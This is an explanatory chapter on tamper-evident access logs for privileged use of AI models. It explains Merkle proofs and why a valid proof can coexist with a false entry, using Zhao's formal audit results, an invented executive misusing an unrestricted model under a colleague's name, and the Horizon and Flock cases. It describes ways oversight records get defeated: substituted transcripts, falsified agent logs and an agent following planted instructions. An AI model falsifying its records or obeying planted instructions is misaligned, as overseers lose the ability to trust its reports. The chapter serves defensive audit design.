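# Append-only logs and the truth of their entries in records of AI model access

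## What an AI access log records and what its cryptography proves

An AI access log records how people or AI agents with privileged access use an AI model. Privileged access means, for instance, that an employee can query a version of the model without the usual refusals and filters, or that a government office has a model the public cannot get. Each entry in the log describes one session or one request. Developers and outside bodies can keep the log in a tamper-evident form, so that an outsider can detect whether anyone has later altered or deleted an entry. The cryptography behind this is old and well understood, but it protects an entry only once the log has accepted it. It does not prove that the entry was true when written, and the ways of establishing that are much weaker.

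### Why log insiders, and who does what

Safeguards on a public AI product constrain its customers much more than the people who run it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* accordingly lists preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" alongside preventing dangerous use by customers. The gravest worry is that somebody near the top of a developer or a government uses an unrestricted model to take power they have no right to. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a LessWrong post, connects this worry to the restricted release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities. Restricting access lets critical organisations strengthen their defences first, but it also leaves a small number of private actors, who presumably have the model themselves, to decide who gets a strategically important technology.

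A log can leave a trace of an insider's actions that somebody outside the insider's chain of command can read, but it does not stop those actions. An ordinary login database is a poor trace because the developer's administrators can edit it, and they, or the executives they answer to, are among the people it is meant to constrain.

In a tamper-evident log, the submitter composes an entry and sends it to the log operator, who accepts entries, arranges them and signs the result. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, distinguishes monitors, who read every new entry, from auditing, which checks that the operator has kept its promises. For an AI access log, one outside body, such as a regulator, could do both, and is here called the auditor. The developer would normally be the submitter, since its systems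 record who logged in and its staff know why. Even if the log operator is outside the company, the developer still writes the entries.

### The fields of an entry

Documents about AI agents describe what a log entry might hold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, and advises deployers to add tamper evidence. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a draft specification, lists requirements common to existing compliance frameworks, including a timestamp, the actor, the type of action, the input and output, and a retention period. Munoz (2026), in *WIMSE Authorization Evidence*, a draft for the internet standards body, cites a minimum set of audit fields that begins with the agent's authenticated identifier, the person on whose behalf it acts,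 and the resource or tool it used.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, from 2 December 2027 for one class of uses and from 2 August 2028 for another. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

The fields in a log entry can differ in reliability because they come from different sources. Zhao gives two sample records from an imaginary office agent that emails documents. Both list the agent's name and version, the user, the tool, a hash of the attachment and the time. The first also cites a permission that a separate server issued, so an auditor can check it there. The second cites only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the agent wrote that line itself. In access logs for human users, too,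 a clock supplies the time and a login system supplies the name, but a person usually types in the reason for the access.

The following example, used throughout, is invented. A developer logs every session with an unrestricted version of its best model and submits the entries to an outside body, which runs the log honestly. The middle column shows the contents of one entry, and the right-hand column gives the facts.

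| Field | What the entry contains | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (the person or agent the entry names as having acted) | A. Rivera, researcher | A senior executive who administers accounts used Rivera's session |
| Model | Unrestricted version | The same |
| Declared purpose | Safety evaluation, ticket 4471 | Planning to take control of an election authority |
| Summary | Tested refusals on election questions | The executive worked on the plan with the model |
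| Transcript hash | A 32-byte value | Nobody outside the developer has seen the file behind it |

The transcript is the full text of the session's prompts, outputs and tool calls. Log designs commonly record a hash of it instead. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to building logs for arbitrary data, recommends logging a hash and storing the content separately when the content is very large or should not be public. How much the hash constrains the submitter depends on who can open the stored transcript and when.

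### Building the tree

A hash function, written H below, turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A Merkle tree applies the function repeatedly until a single hash represents a whole list of entries.

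Suppose the log holds eight entries, e0 to e7, and the Rivera entry is e5. The log uses the construction Laurie and colleagues specify, which works for any kind of data.

The operator first hashes each entry with a zero byte in front of it, so h0 = H(0x00 || e0) and so on up to h7, where || joins two strings end to end. The operator then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, puts a byte with the value one in front of each pair, and hashes again. This gives h01 = H(0x01 || h0 || h1), and likewise h23, h45 and h67. Repeating the step gives h0123 and h4567, and then the top hash, or root, H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567).

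```
                      root
                /              \
           h0123                h4567
          /     \              /     \
       h01       h23        h45       h67
      /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
     h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
     |    |    |    |     |    |    |    |
     e0   e1   e2   e3    e4   e5   e6   e7
```

The log's security depends on the two different prefix bytes. Without them, someone could present the 64 bytes of h4 and h5 joined together as an entry and "prove" that it was in the log, because its hash would equal h45. With the prefixes, an entry and an inner node can never have the same hash input.

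The operator now signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the root and a timestamp. Anyone with the operator's public key can check the signature. If somebody later changes the name in e5 from A. Rivera to B. Rivera, h5 changes, and with it h45, h4567 and the root. The other eleven hashes stay the same, but the root no longer matches the one in the signed head.

**An inclusion proof** is a short list of hashes showing that a given entry is in the tree. The auditor has the text of e5 and the signed head, and asks the operator for proof. The operator sends three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The auditor then computes

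- h5 = H(0x00 || e5), from the text of the entry;
- h45 = H(0x01 || h4 || h5);
- h4567 = H(0x01 || h45 || h67);
- root = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567).

If the last value equals the root in the signed head, e5 is in the tree. The auditor does not need to see the other seven entries.

**A consistency proof** shows that a later tree contains an earlier one unchanged. Say the auditor saved a signed head on the day the Rivera entry went in, when the log had six entries. A tree whose size is not a power of two splits at the largest power of two below that size, so the six-entry root was H(0x01 || h0123 || h45). Two more entries have arrived since. The operator sends h45, h67 and h0123. The auditor recomputes the old root from h0123 and h45 and compares it with the saved head, then recomputes the new root from all three hashes and compares it with the new head. Both comparisons use the same h0123 and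 h45, so the first six entries must be the same in both trees. If the executive had talked the operator into rewriting e5, the operator could pass both comparisons only by finding two different inputs with the same hash.

These proofs stay short because each level of the tree halves the number of entries left. With eight entries, an inclusion proof needs three hashes, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ten million entries lie between 2²³ (about 8.4 million) and 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), so an inclusion proof needs at most 24 hashes, which is 768 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof needs at most 25. An auditor on a laptop can check that an entry is in a log of that size almost instantly.

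### What the auditor knows once the proofs check

If every check passes, the auditor knows that somebody with the operator's signing key signed a head over a list of eight entries, that the sixth entry is byte for byte the text in hand, and that the first six entries are the same six that the saved head covered. The auditor also knows that the Rivera entry is at least as old as the saved head. The auditor's own note of when that head arrived is the safest evidence of its date, since the timestamp inside it is only the operator's claim.

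*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, by Dowling, Günther and colleagues, proves that a dishonest operator cannot show two different lists of entries under one root, assuming nobody can find a collision in the hash function. Under the same assumption, the operator cannot produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is missing from the list, or a valid consistency proof between two lists when the earlier is not the beginning of the later. Doing any of these would yield a collision. The paper also proves that a dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry it had promised to include, with the additional assumption that nobody can forge the operator's signature.

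Their model attaches no meaning to the entries, so the theorems hold for the Rivera entry just as they would for eight strings of random letters. It also leaves out threats in which a party fails to act, such as a submitter who never sends an entry.

The proofs also don't show whether everyone sees the same log. An operator could keep two trees, one with the Rivera entry and one without, and show the first to the company's board and the second to a regulator. Each tree would pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues state that a misbehaving log can evade auditing this way, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party until some mechanism for comparing views exists. Readers can detect this by comparing the signed heads they have received, because two heads with the same number of entries but different roots are signed proof of misconduct. An access log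 would have few readers, so this comparison would be easy to arrange, but each reader might assume that someone else was doing it.

A plain log also offers no short proof that something is absent from it. To confirm that the executive's name appears nowhere, a regulator has to download and check every entry. A search service run by the operator could leave out a match, and nothing in the log would expose the omission. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) calls proof of absence "impractical" for a log and offers a second structure, a verifiable map, which can show efficiently that a key has no value.

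Admission rules add a little to what the auditor knows. Google suggests that an operator check that a submission has the right format and is signed with one of a limited set of keys before accepting it. The Rivera entry would pass, because every field is filled in and it is signed with the developer's key. The auditor then also knows that the developer, or whoever had its key, submitted this text.

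transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article for builders of such systems, separates four things people mean by verifying a log: checking that an entry is in it, that it has only grown, that all users see the same entries, and that the entries themselves show no wrongdoing. The first three test the operator. People who have done one or more of them tend to believe that they have verified the log, and the article warns them that "Lies can also be recorded in logs." In the Rivera case all three come out clean, and the auditor still has no idea who was at the keyboard. No further check on the log alone could help, because a false entry hashes as well as a true one.

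### Why website certificates are an easier case

Most of this design comes from Certificate Transparency, whose track record can lead people to expect the same from an access log. A website certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a domain name. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, so a break-in at one can endanger sites that have never dealt with it. In 2011 an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from the Dutch authority DigiNotar. The certificate dated from July, but the large-scale interception of users in Iran was discovered only on 28 August. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs so that domain owners can look for ones they never ordered. Dowling and colleagues recount that in September 2015, Google employees found unrequested certificates for two Google subdomains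 three days after the authority Thawte had issued them.

Certificate Transparency works so well because each log entry contains the certificate's own signed content, along with a timestamp and a hash identifying the issuer's key. When a browser receives a certificate from a website, it can rebuild the entry and check the log operator's signature against it. The bytes the browser relies on are therefore the same bytes that are in the log. An attacker who logs a harmless certificate and uses another gains nothing, because the signature will not match. If the attacker logs nothing, a strict browser will refuse the certificate. Laurie and colleagues describe such refusal as the eventual intent of the system, and it would force attackers to either put the evidence in a public log or go without a usable certificate.

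These logs can contain false entries too. The DigiNotar certificate for google.com was false because the key in it did not belong to Google. But a domain owner can recognise such a certificate from its log entry alone, because it knows which certificates it ordered. The authority also cannot dismiss the entry as a clerical error. Under the specification, even a precertificate, which an authority may log to announce a certificate before issuing it, is a binding intent to issue, and misissuing one counts as misissuing the certificate.

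An access-log entry has neither support. It describes an event that may well be over by the time the entry reaches the log. In the invented case, the model answered the executive without any part of the system consulting the entry, and it would have answered the same way if the entry had been accurate or had never existed. The auditor also does not receive the session the way a browser receives a certificate, and so has nothing to compare with the entry.

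Other logs fall between these two cases, and transparency.dev sorts them by who can check an entry. The log for the Go programming language records a hash for each version of each software module, and anyone can confirm that no version has two different hashes. The firmware log for USB armory, a small computer, records which source code and build tools produced each release, so anyone can repeat the build and compare the result. Sigstore, a service for signing software, logs signatures with the identity that supposedly made them, and only the owner of that identity can tell whether a signature is theirs. An access log that names people is most like Sigstore. Rivera is the only honest person who could see at once that the entry was wrong, and only if the developer lets her see the log and she thinks to read it.

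## Why a valid proof is compatible with a false entry

### Two histories with the same log

If the Rivera entry had been true, Rivera would have opened ticket 4471 that day and tested how the unrestricted model refuses questions about elections. The developer's system would then have composed the entry and sent it to the log operator. If the entry is false, and a senior executive used Rivera's session to plan the takeover of an election authority, the developer's system still sent the operator the same entry at the same moment.

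The operator receives identical bytes in both histories, and the other seven entries are also the same, so it signs the same tree head and hands out the same proofs. Any test an auditor applies to this material will give the same result in both histories, so a test that rejects the false entry also rejects an honest researcher's record of her work. Using a longer hash or replacing the operator with a blockchain would not help, because the two histories differ only in events that took place before the log received anything.

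The transcript hash depends on what happened in the session only if the submitter hashes the real transcript. A submitter could invent a dull conversation in which Rivera asks about elections and the model declines, and hash that. In the honest history, that conversation really took place. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a working paper that proposes anchoring hashes of AI agents' records on a blockchain, describes how a compromised logging pipeline could suppress the real communication and anchor a harmless substitute. An auditor who later asked for the file would get the substitute, and it would match the hash.

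The argument holds only if a dishonest submitter can produce exactly the bytes that an honest one would have sent. This is trivial for a purpose that the submitter types in. It would be harder if each entry had to include a signature from a key inside Rivera's badge, and the executive didn't have the badge. The two histories would then produce different bytes, and the operator could refuse the entry. So the argument applies only to fields whose content the submitter is free to choose. Any remedy has to make some record depend on what happened in a way the submitter cannot imitate.

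### A lemma, a proposition and three corollaries

Zhao gives a formal version of this argument, using the office agent from the two earlier sample records. The firm that runs the agent states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a statement until four things are fixed: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it (obtainable from named writers), and the rule for deciding. Zhao adapts this list from a requirement in professional assurance work, where practitioners ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

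Rewritten this way, the firm's claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the email goes out. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

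An audit of the claim ends in one of three verdicts:

- CONTRADICTED, if the records establish that at least one email in scope broke the policy.
- SUPPORTED, if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope and each one conforms.
- UNDECIDABLE in all other cases, and the auditor then names the missing record.

The example has four emails.

| Email | The agent's own log | Records the agent does not write | Finding |
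|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | The server logged a person's approval of that grant, and the gateway logged a matching delivery three or four seconds later | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Only a confirmation in the agent's chat window | The gateway logged the delivery, and a complete server log holds no grant for it | Broke the policy, so the March claim is CONTRADICTED |
| tx-31 | No grant, and no identifier linking it to other records | The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration | UNDECIDABLE |
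| A fourth email | No entry, although the log is signed and verifies | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account, which others share | UNDECIDABLE |

The theorems assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log, and that it may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot tamper with their records. A world is one complete history of the period, including the records, that fits these assumptions. A sound rule maps records to a verdict and never returns SUPPORTED when the claim is false or CONTRADICTED when it is true.

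**Lemma 1.** If a sound rule reads the same records in two worlds, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule returns UNDECIDABLE. It must return the same verdict in both worlds, but SUPPORTED would be wrong in one and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in the other.

**Proposition 1.** Suppose the records show an action in scope, and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period contains no grant covering it. Then CONTRADICTED is correct in every world with those records. The action must have taken place, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, and any grant for it would be in the log.

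**Corollary 1** concerns coverage. If a violating action could be added to any world without changing the independent records that a rule reads, then a sound rule never returns SUPPORTED. Suppose the claim is true in some world, and we add a violating action that the audited party leaves out of its log. The claim is now false, but the rule reads the same records as before, so Lemma 1 applies. The corollary covers every rule that reads only the audited party's log.

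Under Corollary 2, if the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, and the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, no sound rule returns SUPPORTED. The same records could exist even if nobody had approved that action.

**Corollary 3** applies the first corollary to cryptography. Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders cannot justify SUPPORTED, because they stay the same when the audited party leaves out an action.

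The corollaries describe what a rule cannot do, and the limited experimental evidence is consistent with them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software write false records in 28 runs, and its hash chain verified in all of them. Zhao calls the corollaries necessary conditions only, so an outside record can still fall short, for instance if some emails can bypass the gateway. The emails are teaching examples, and nobody has yet tested the method in a real audit.

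### Why one exception is enough to refute

Proposition 1 and Corollary 1 together imply that a claim is much easier to refute than to support. If the developer claims that all 10,000 sessions with its unrestricted model last year matched their entries, a single authentic recording of the executive's session is enough to refute the claim, but it would remain unsupported even if 9,999 sessions were checked and found in order. Even checking all 10,000 would not show whether anybody used the model without producing an entry, because that cannot be determined from the existing entries.

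Refutation also requires evidence when the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval. The auditor can call tx-23 a violation only because the server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have approved it. The log for tx-31 is gone, and a person may well have approved that email. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the email.

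It is fair to object that sound rules never make a mistake, while real auditors accept some risk of error. Zhao sets aside sampling and materiality, which financial auditors use to manage that risk. But the two-histories argument still applies to an auditor who thinks in probabilities. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 sessions were abusive and that all ten abusers filed clean entries. The auditor should then put the chance of abuse at 1 in 1,000 both before and after reading a clean entry. If five of the ten had carelessly left something suspicious in their entries, 5 of the remaining 9,995 clean entries would be false, or about 1 in 2,000. Reading the log helps to the extent that abusers are careless, and an executive with administrators to help is probably less careless than most.

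### Invented and mislabelled entries

The Rivera entry does not fit Zhao's model, because the audited party in that model never records an action it did not take. A mislabelled entry is both an omission and an invention, because the log lacks the executive's session and contains a session of Rivera's that never took place. The chapter does not include the following extension to cover such entries.

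If the audited party can write anything in its own log and the other assumptions stay the same, Lemma 1 still holds, because its proof uses only the fact that the records are the same. The corollaries also hold, because dropping an assumption adds possible worlds, and a rule that has to be right in more worlds cannot return SUPPORTED more often. If the audited party chooses the content of a field and no independent record limits that choice, no sound rule can return SUPPORTED for that field. An entry now proves only that somebody submitted it, whereas in the original model it proved that the recorded action had happened.

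Proposition 1 is weaker if the audited party can invent log entries, because its proof assumes that the party invents nothing. In tx-23, the gateway recorded the email leaving an account that several people share, so only the agent's own log ties the email to the agent. If the team could have invented that log entry, the auditor no longer knows who sent the email, and the verdict goes back to UNDECIDABLE until the gateway also records which program connected to it.

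An incriminating entry in an access log needs outside evidence as much as an innocent one does. A company as a whole rarely fabricates evidence against itself, but the person who controls an entry may not be the person it names. An administrator could record an abusive session under a rival's name.

An auditor can still use the log alone to find entries that contradict each other. If two entries attribute the same session to different people, at least one is false. An entry is also false if its recorded session start is later than the time the auditor saved a tree head that includes the entry. The log alone can therefore sometimes refute the claim that every entry is accurate, but it can never support that claim. A careful submitter will avoid such contradictions, and the Rivera entry contains none.

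### How standards and log designs state the limit

The Internet Engineering Task Force published RFC 9943, a general architecture for logs of signed statements, in March 2026. It applies the approach of Certificate Transparency to statements about any product, such as a list of a program's components. An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. In an access log, the developer would be the issuer and the log operator would be the transparency service.

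Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) write in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Issuers can make false statements deliberately or by accident. The issuer may later register a statement that supersedes the old one, other issuers may register corrections, and readers decide whom to believe. To correct the Rivera entry, either the developer would have to correct itself or Rivera would need the right to submit entries.

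The checks at registration do not establish that an entry is true. The mandatory checks, like the admission rules that Google suggests, cover only the signature and the outer format. The service treats the statement inside as opaque, and the issuer may even encrypt it. A service may add rules about content, such as requiring a ticket number in an access log, but the executive can enter a ticket number whether or not the entry is true.

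Issuers can also refuse to register some or all of their statements. Birkholz and colleagues make the recipient responsible for rejecting any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a service the recipient trusts. A strict browser applies the same rule to certificates, but the rule has no effect in the invented case, because the model answers without waiting for a receipt.

According to the architecture, readers also should not assume that statements appear in the log in the order issuers made them. Similarly, a saved tree head for an access log does not show how long after the session someone wrote the entry. The developer could have written the Rivera entry three weeks after the session, once it knew which questions the auditor was asking.

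Designs for AI agents have the same limits. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that chains the hashes of an agent's actions and periodically publishes a summary hash on a blockchain. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork of the record, with no false alarms. All four are attacks on existing entries. The threat model assumes an attacker takes over the machine at some point, after which the recorder cannot guarantee that new entries are true. The designers also explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

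That is a reasonable model for a hacker who breaks in from outside, because the entries written before the break-in are safe. An insider who administers the recorder has controlled it since before the first entry, so none of the entries are protected. Brömme suggests controls on the recording side, including signed event records, hardware-backed keys, separation of duties and independent monitoring of the pipeline. These would make the Rivera entry harder to produce if the executive has no authority over the people who hold the keys and do the monitoring.

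### Clark and Wilson, and what auditors test

Computer security researchers drew this distinction long before transparency logs existed. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a model of data integrity for business systems, arguing that earlier work had focused on military secrecy and neglected commercial needs. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) collects the results of a workshop that tested the model in October 1987.

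The model is designed for both internal and external consistency. Double-entry bookkeeping is the standard example of internal consistency, because a transaction changes both accounts or neither, so the books always balance. External consistency is agreement between the data and the world. Balanced books don't guarantee it, since they can list stock that isn't in the warehouse.

Clark and Wilson divide their rules into those a computer can enforce and those people have to certify. People must certify that trusted data correspond to the real world, and that programs write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct each operation. According to the workshop's summary, certification is generally much more difficult than enforcement, so the model is designed to require as little of it as possible. With Merkle trees, a laptop can now check one part of the logging rule, that the log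 is append-only, but people still have to check that the data correspond to the real world.

One of the workshop's groups gave advice close to what agent researchers give now. It called reconciling logs with the environment a key way to keep data in agreement with the outside world. It also preferred several independent logs and warned against relying too much on a program's log of its own operations. The group accepted that some events are visible only to the program, which must therefore log them. This is awkward for access logs, since the content of a session may be visible only to the software that ran it.

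The model also requires separation of duties. In the workshop's example, different people request a purchase, issue the order, receive the goods and authorise the payment, so a fake purchase needs several people to cooperate. In the invented case, one executive can both administer accounts and use the AI model, so no second person has to cooperate in the lie.

Financial auditors judge whether a company's books are right by testing separate assertions. Zhao borrows two of them from the international auditing standard ISA 315: occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the company recorded every event). Auditors also test accuracy (the amounts and other details are right) and classification (each transaction is in the proper account).

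The Rivera entry does best on occurrence, because a session with that model did take place at that time. It fails on accuracy because the name and summary are wrong, and on classification because a plot is labeled a safety evaluation. Completeness concerns the other sessions, which have no entry.

To test completeness, auditors start from an outside source, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace each item into the books. To test occurrence, they trace entries in the books back to the outside source. Zhao recommends doing both with an agent's log and the gateway's. Both tests could miss the Rivera entry. An accurate outside list of session times would show one session where the log has one entry, so the two would match in both directions. To catch the false entry, the outside record must also contain the user's identity or the content of the session.

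### Who could check each field

The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software Trillian, is a method for finding out whether anyone can check a claim. A claimant makes a claim, and a believer acts on it but would not if they knew it was false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and an arbiter does something about false claims. With website certificates, the claimant is the certificate authority, the believer is the browser, the verifier is the domain owner and the arbiter is the browser's maker. The claimant must sign a statement, a reader must be able to work out the claim from that statement alone, and the claim must be falsifiable.

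According to Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a log lets verifiers discover every claim that believers rely on, but the signature on its tree head doesn't show whether those claims are true. The documentation recommends a log only after somebody has worked out the claims and their verifiers, and excludes cases where people "just want to write to a log".

An entry often contains several claims, and each needs its own verifier. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of an invented phone maker, PhoneCo, that logs the hash and version number of every software update. Only PhoneCo's security team can say whether a hash belongs to a genuine release. Anyone who reads the log can check that no version number appears twice. A security company can examine the update for malicious code. Without these checks, the log would not protect PhoneCo's customers, because a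 thief with the company's signing key could log a fake update and the phones would install it.

The same exercise for the Rivera entry gives the following result.

| Field | The claim | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Rivera was the user | Rivera | Sight of the entry. She could deny it, but might not know who the user was |
| Model | The session ran on the unrestricted version | The staff who run the serving system | The system's own records |
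| Declared purpose | Safety evaluation under ticket 4471 | Whoever assigned the ticket | The ticket and the transcript. Neither settles what the user intended |
| Summary | The session tested refusals on election questions | Anyone able to understand the transcript | The real transcript |
| Transcript hash | The stored file is a record of this session | Anyone with the file can match it to the hash | A separate copy of the session, to show that it is the right file |

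The declared purpose barely meets the requirement that claims be falsifiable. If the auditor found the real transcript, the executive could say that asking the model for help with seizing an election authority was the evaluation. Zhao says of the email case that no record can show what a user understood or intended, and the same holds here. A developer could replace the declared purpose with a narrower claim, such as that the user ran a named set of test prompts assigned by a named manager. An auditor with the transcript could find that claim false.

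It is less obvious who relies on an entry in an access log than who relies on a certificate. A browser acts on a certificate by opening a connection. The outside body that reads an access log acts on a clean entry by leaving the developer alone, so if the entry is false, nothing happens that might lead anyone to check it again.

The verifiers in the table are also much weaker than those in the certificate case. A domain owner doesn't work for the certificate authority and is the main victim of a bad certificate, so it has good reason to complain. Nearly everyone in the table works for the developer that made the claim, and the executive may outrank them all. Rivera has the strongest motive to object, since the entry puts her name on somebody else's session. But to be sure of finding it, she would have to read every entry, as transparency.dev requires of verifiers, and that includes the records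 of all her colleagues' sensitive work. If the developer instead picks out the entries that name her, the executive can have e5 left out.

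## Entries that name the wrong person or agent

Rivera's name reached the log through a series of steps, and nobody looked to see who was at the keyboard. A person uses a device, which presents a credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key, to unlock an account. The account opens a session, during which the system accepts requests without asking for the credential again. A program then copies the account's name into the principal field. The entry names the right person only if nothing went wrong at any of these steps.

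| Link | What the system takes for granted | How the name goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person to device | The laptop's owner is using it | Someone sits down at an unlocked laptop, or controls it remotely |
| Device to credential | Only the owner's devices hold the credential | The owner tells a colleague the password, or malware copies it |
| Credential to account | The credential belongs to the account's owner | An administrator resets the password or registers a second key |
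| Account to session | One account means one user | A team shares the account, or an AI agent runs under it |
| Session to log field | The software writes the name of whoever acted | The software writes the name of whoever was logged on |

The executive in the invented case administers accounts, so could have broken in at several of these links. Resetting Rivera's password would have alerted her by locking her out the next morning, but registering a second key on her account or taking over a session she had opened would have left her nothing to notice.

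Shared accounts and service accounts (which belong to programs) cause a different problem. An entry that names "eval-pipeline" may be accurate, but it doesn't identify a person the auditor can question. The auditor can at least see that a person is missing. If the outside body refuses every entry without a human name, it should ask where the developer's software will get the name, because the software could easily fill in whoever is logged on.

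### Horizon's inserted transactions

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for UK Post Office branches, recorded entries under the wrong person's name. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make good the shortfalls it showed, so it mattered who had entered what. In the High Court's *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

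The misattribution arose in the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010. A messaging program called Riposte stored each transaction as a message. When Fujitsu's support staff inserted a message at a branch counter, Riposte added the counter number, the time and the user ID. It took the user ID from whoever was logged on at that counter, and left it blank if nobody was. An insertion made while a subpostmaster was logged on there therefore carried the subpostmaster's ID, and anyone reading the branch's records would have taken it for the subpostmaster's own work.

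Before the trial, the Post Office argued that outsiders' insertions were easy to spot. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the system, wrote in his first witness statement that the insertions would have a counter number above 32, which no branch counter had. A colleague had told him this, but it was wrong. He and another Fujitsu witness corrected it only weeks before the trial, after Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, had described what the support team used to do. Godeseth then explained in court why the marker was unreliable. Downstream programs ignored messages with a counter number above 32, so staff who wanted a correction to take effect had to use a number of 32 or lower. Some picked a number that the branch didn't have, such as 11 for a correction to counter 1, as a hint to the subpostmaster, but the software would also have accepted 1.

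Staff could also attach a comment explaining the insertion, but only in an audit trail that subpostmasters could not see. In a case from 2007, Fujitsu inserted a message to cancel a faulty currency sale at one branch, and an employee wrote in the internal record that "it's best that the branch is not advised". The branch then showed a loss of about $1,000. Fujitsu attributed the loss to the branch, but Fraser found that the correction had caused it.

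The insertions the court examined were repairs, not attempts to frame anyone. A program can record the wrong name even when the submitter is honest, if it treats whoever is logged on as the person who acted. Nobody could establish how often this happened, because Fujitsu kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 those logs recorded only when someone logged on and off. A Merkle tree over Horizon's messages would have preserved the wrong user IDs unchanged.

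### The borrowed Flock login

When someone uses a borrowed login, the log names the wrong person even if the software works as designed. Flock Safety sells police forces cameras that photograph passing cars and a system for searching the number plates. Its log records the account, the time and a reason for each search.

In February and March 2025 an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) searched the Louisville police's Flock database under a local detective's login. According to Louisville Public Media's *A DEA agent used Louisville’s Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025), the detective had earlier shared his password for drug cases the two were working on. A police investigation concluded that he did not know about the new searches, and the DEA did not dispute its findings. Under the detective's account, 150 searches listed immigration or the deportation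 branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as the reason, and all carried his name.

Nothing in the log showed that the name was wrong. Reporters noticed the reasons entered for the searches, which seemed at odds with a city ordinance that strictly limits police help to ICE. Only the internal investigation that followed revealed the shared password. The reporters' story appeared in November, eight months after the last search. If the person using the borrowed password had typed "narcotics" as the reason, the searches might never have drawn attention.

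In a similar case in January 2025, a DEA agent used a Palos Heights, Illinois, police officer's password to search Flock cameras for immigration surveillance, without the officer knowing it was being used for that purpose. 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras* credits the local outlet Unraveled, which learned of the search from group chats it obtained through a records request. *DEA Agent Misuse of License Plate Reader Data* (2025), a summary by the campaign site Ban the Cams, puts the number of searches at 24 and reports that the officer, a detective, called sharing his login common practice. That account is second-hand, but if he was right, many unquestioned entries also carry the wrong name.

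### What a hardware key adds

Louisville's police now require two-factor login for Flock and prohibit officers from sharing credentials for any system. How well two-factor login prevents sharing depends on the second factor. An officer can read a six-digit code to someone over the phone, although the borrower needs a new code for each login. A hardware key is harder to lend. It is a small device, perhaps built into a badge, that holds a private key and never releases it. To log in, the owner touches the device, which signs a fresh random challenge from the system. Two people in different cities can use one password at the same time, but the DEA agent would have had to take the detective's hardware key, and the detective would have noticed it was missing.

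A successful login with such a key proves that a key registered on Rivera's account was present when the session began, but not that the key is Rivera's, since the executive could have had an administrator register another. To help detect this, the developer can submit every key registration to the append-only log as a separate entry, and the auditor can keep a list of keys that staff have shown in person. A key in the log but not on the list would then reveal the false registration.

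The login also verifies the user only at the start of the session. In the invented case, the executive used Rivera's session, which Rivera may well have opened with her own key before leaving her desk. To catch that, the system has to require proof of identity with each request.

### AI agents under a person's account

AI agents make this problem routine. Suppose Rivera leaves an agent querying the unrestricted model overnight. If the agent runs under her account, the log records its queries as hers, including any it makes because it followed instructions planted in a document it read.

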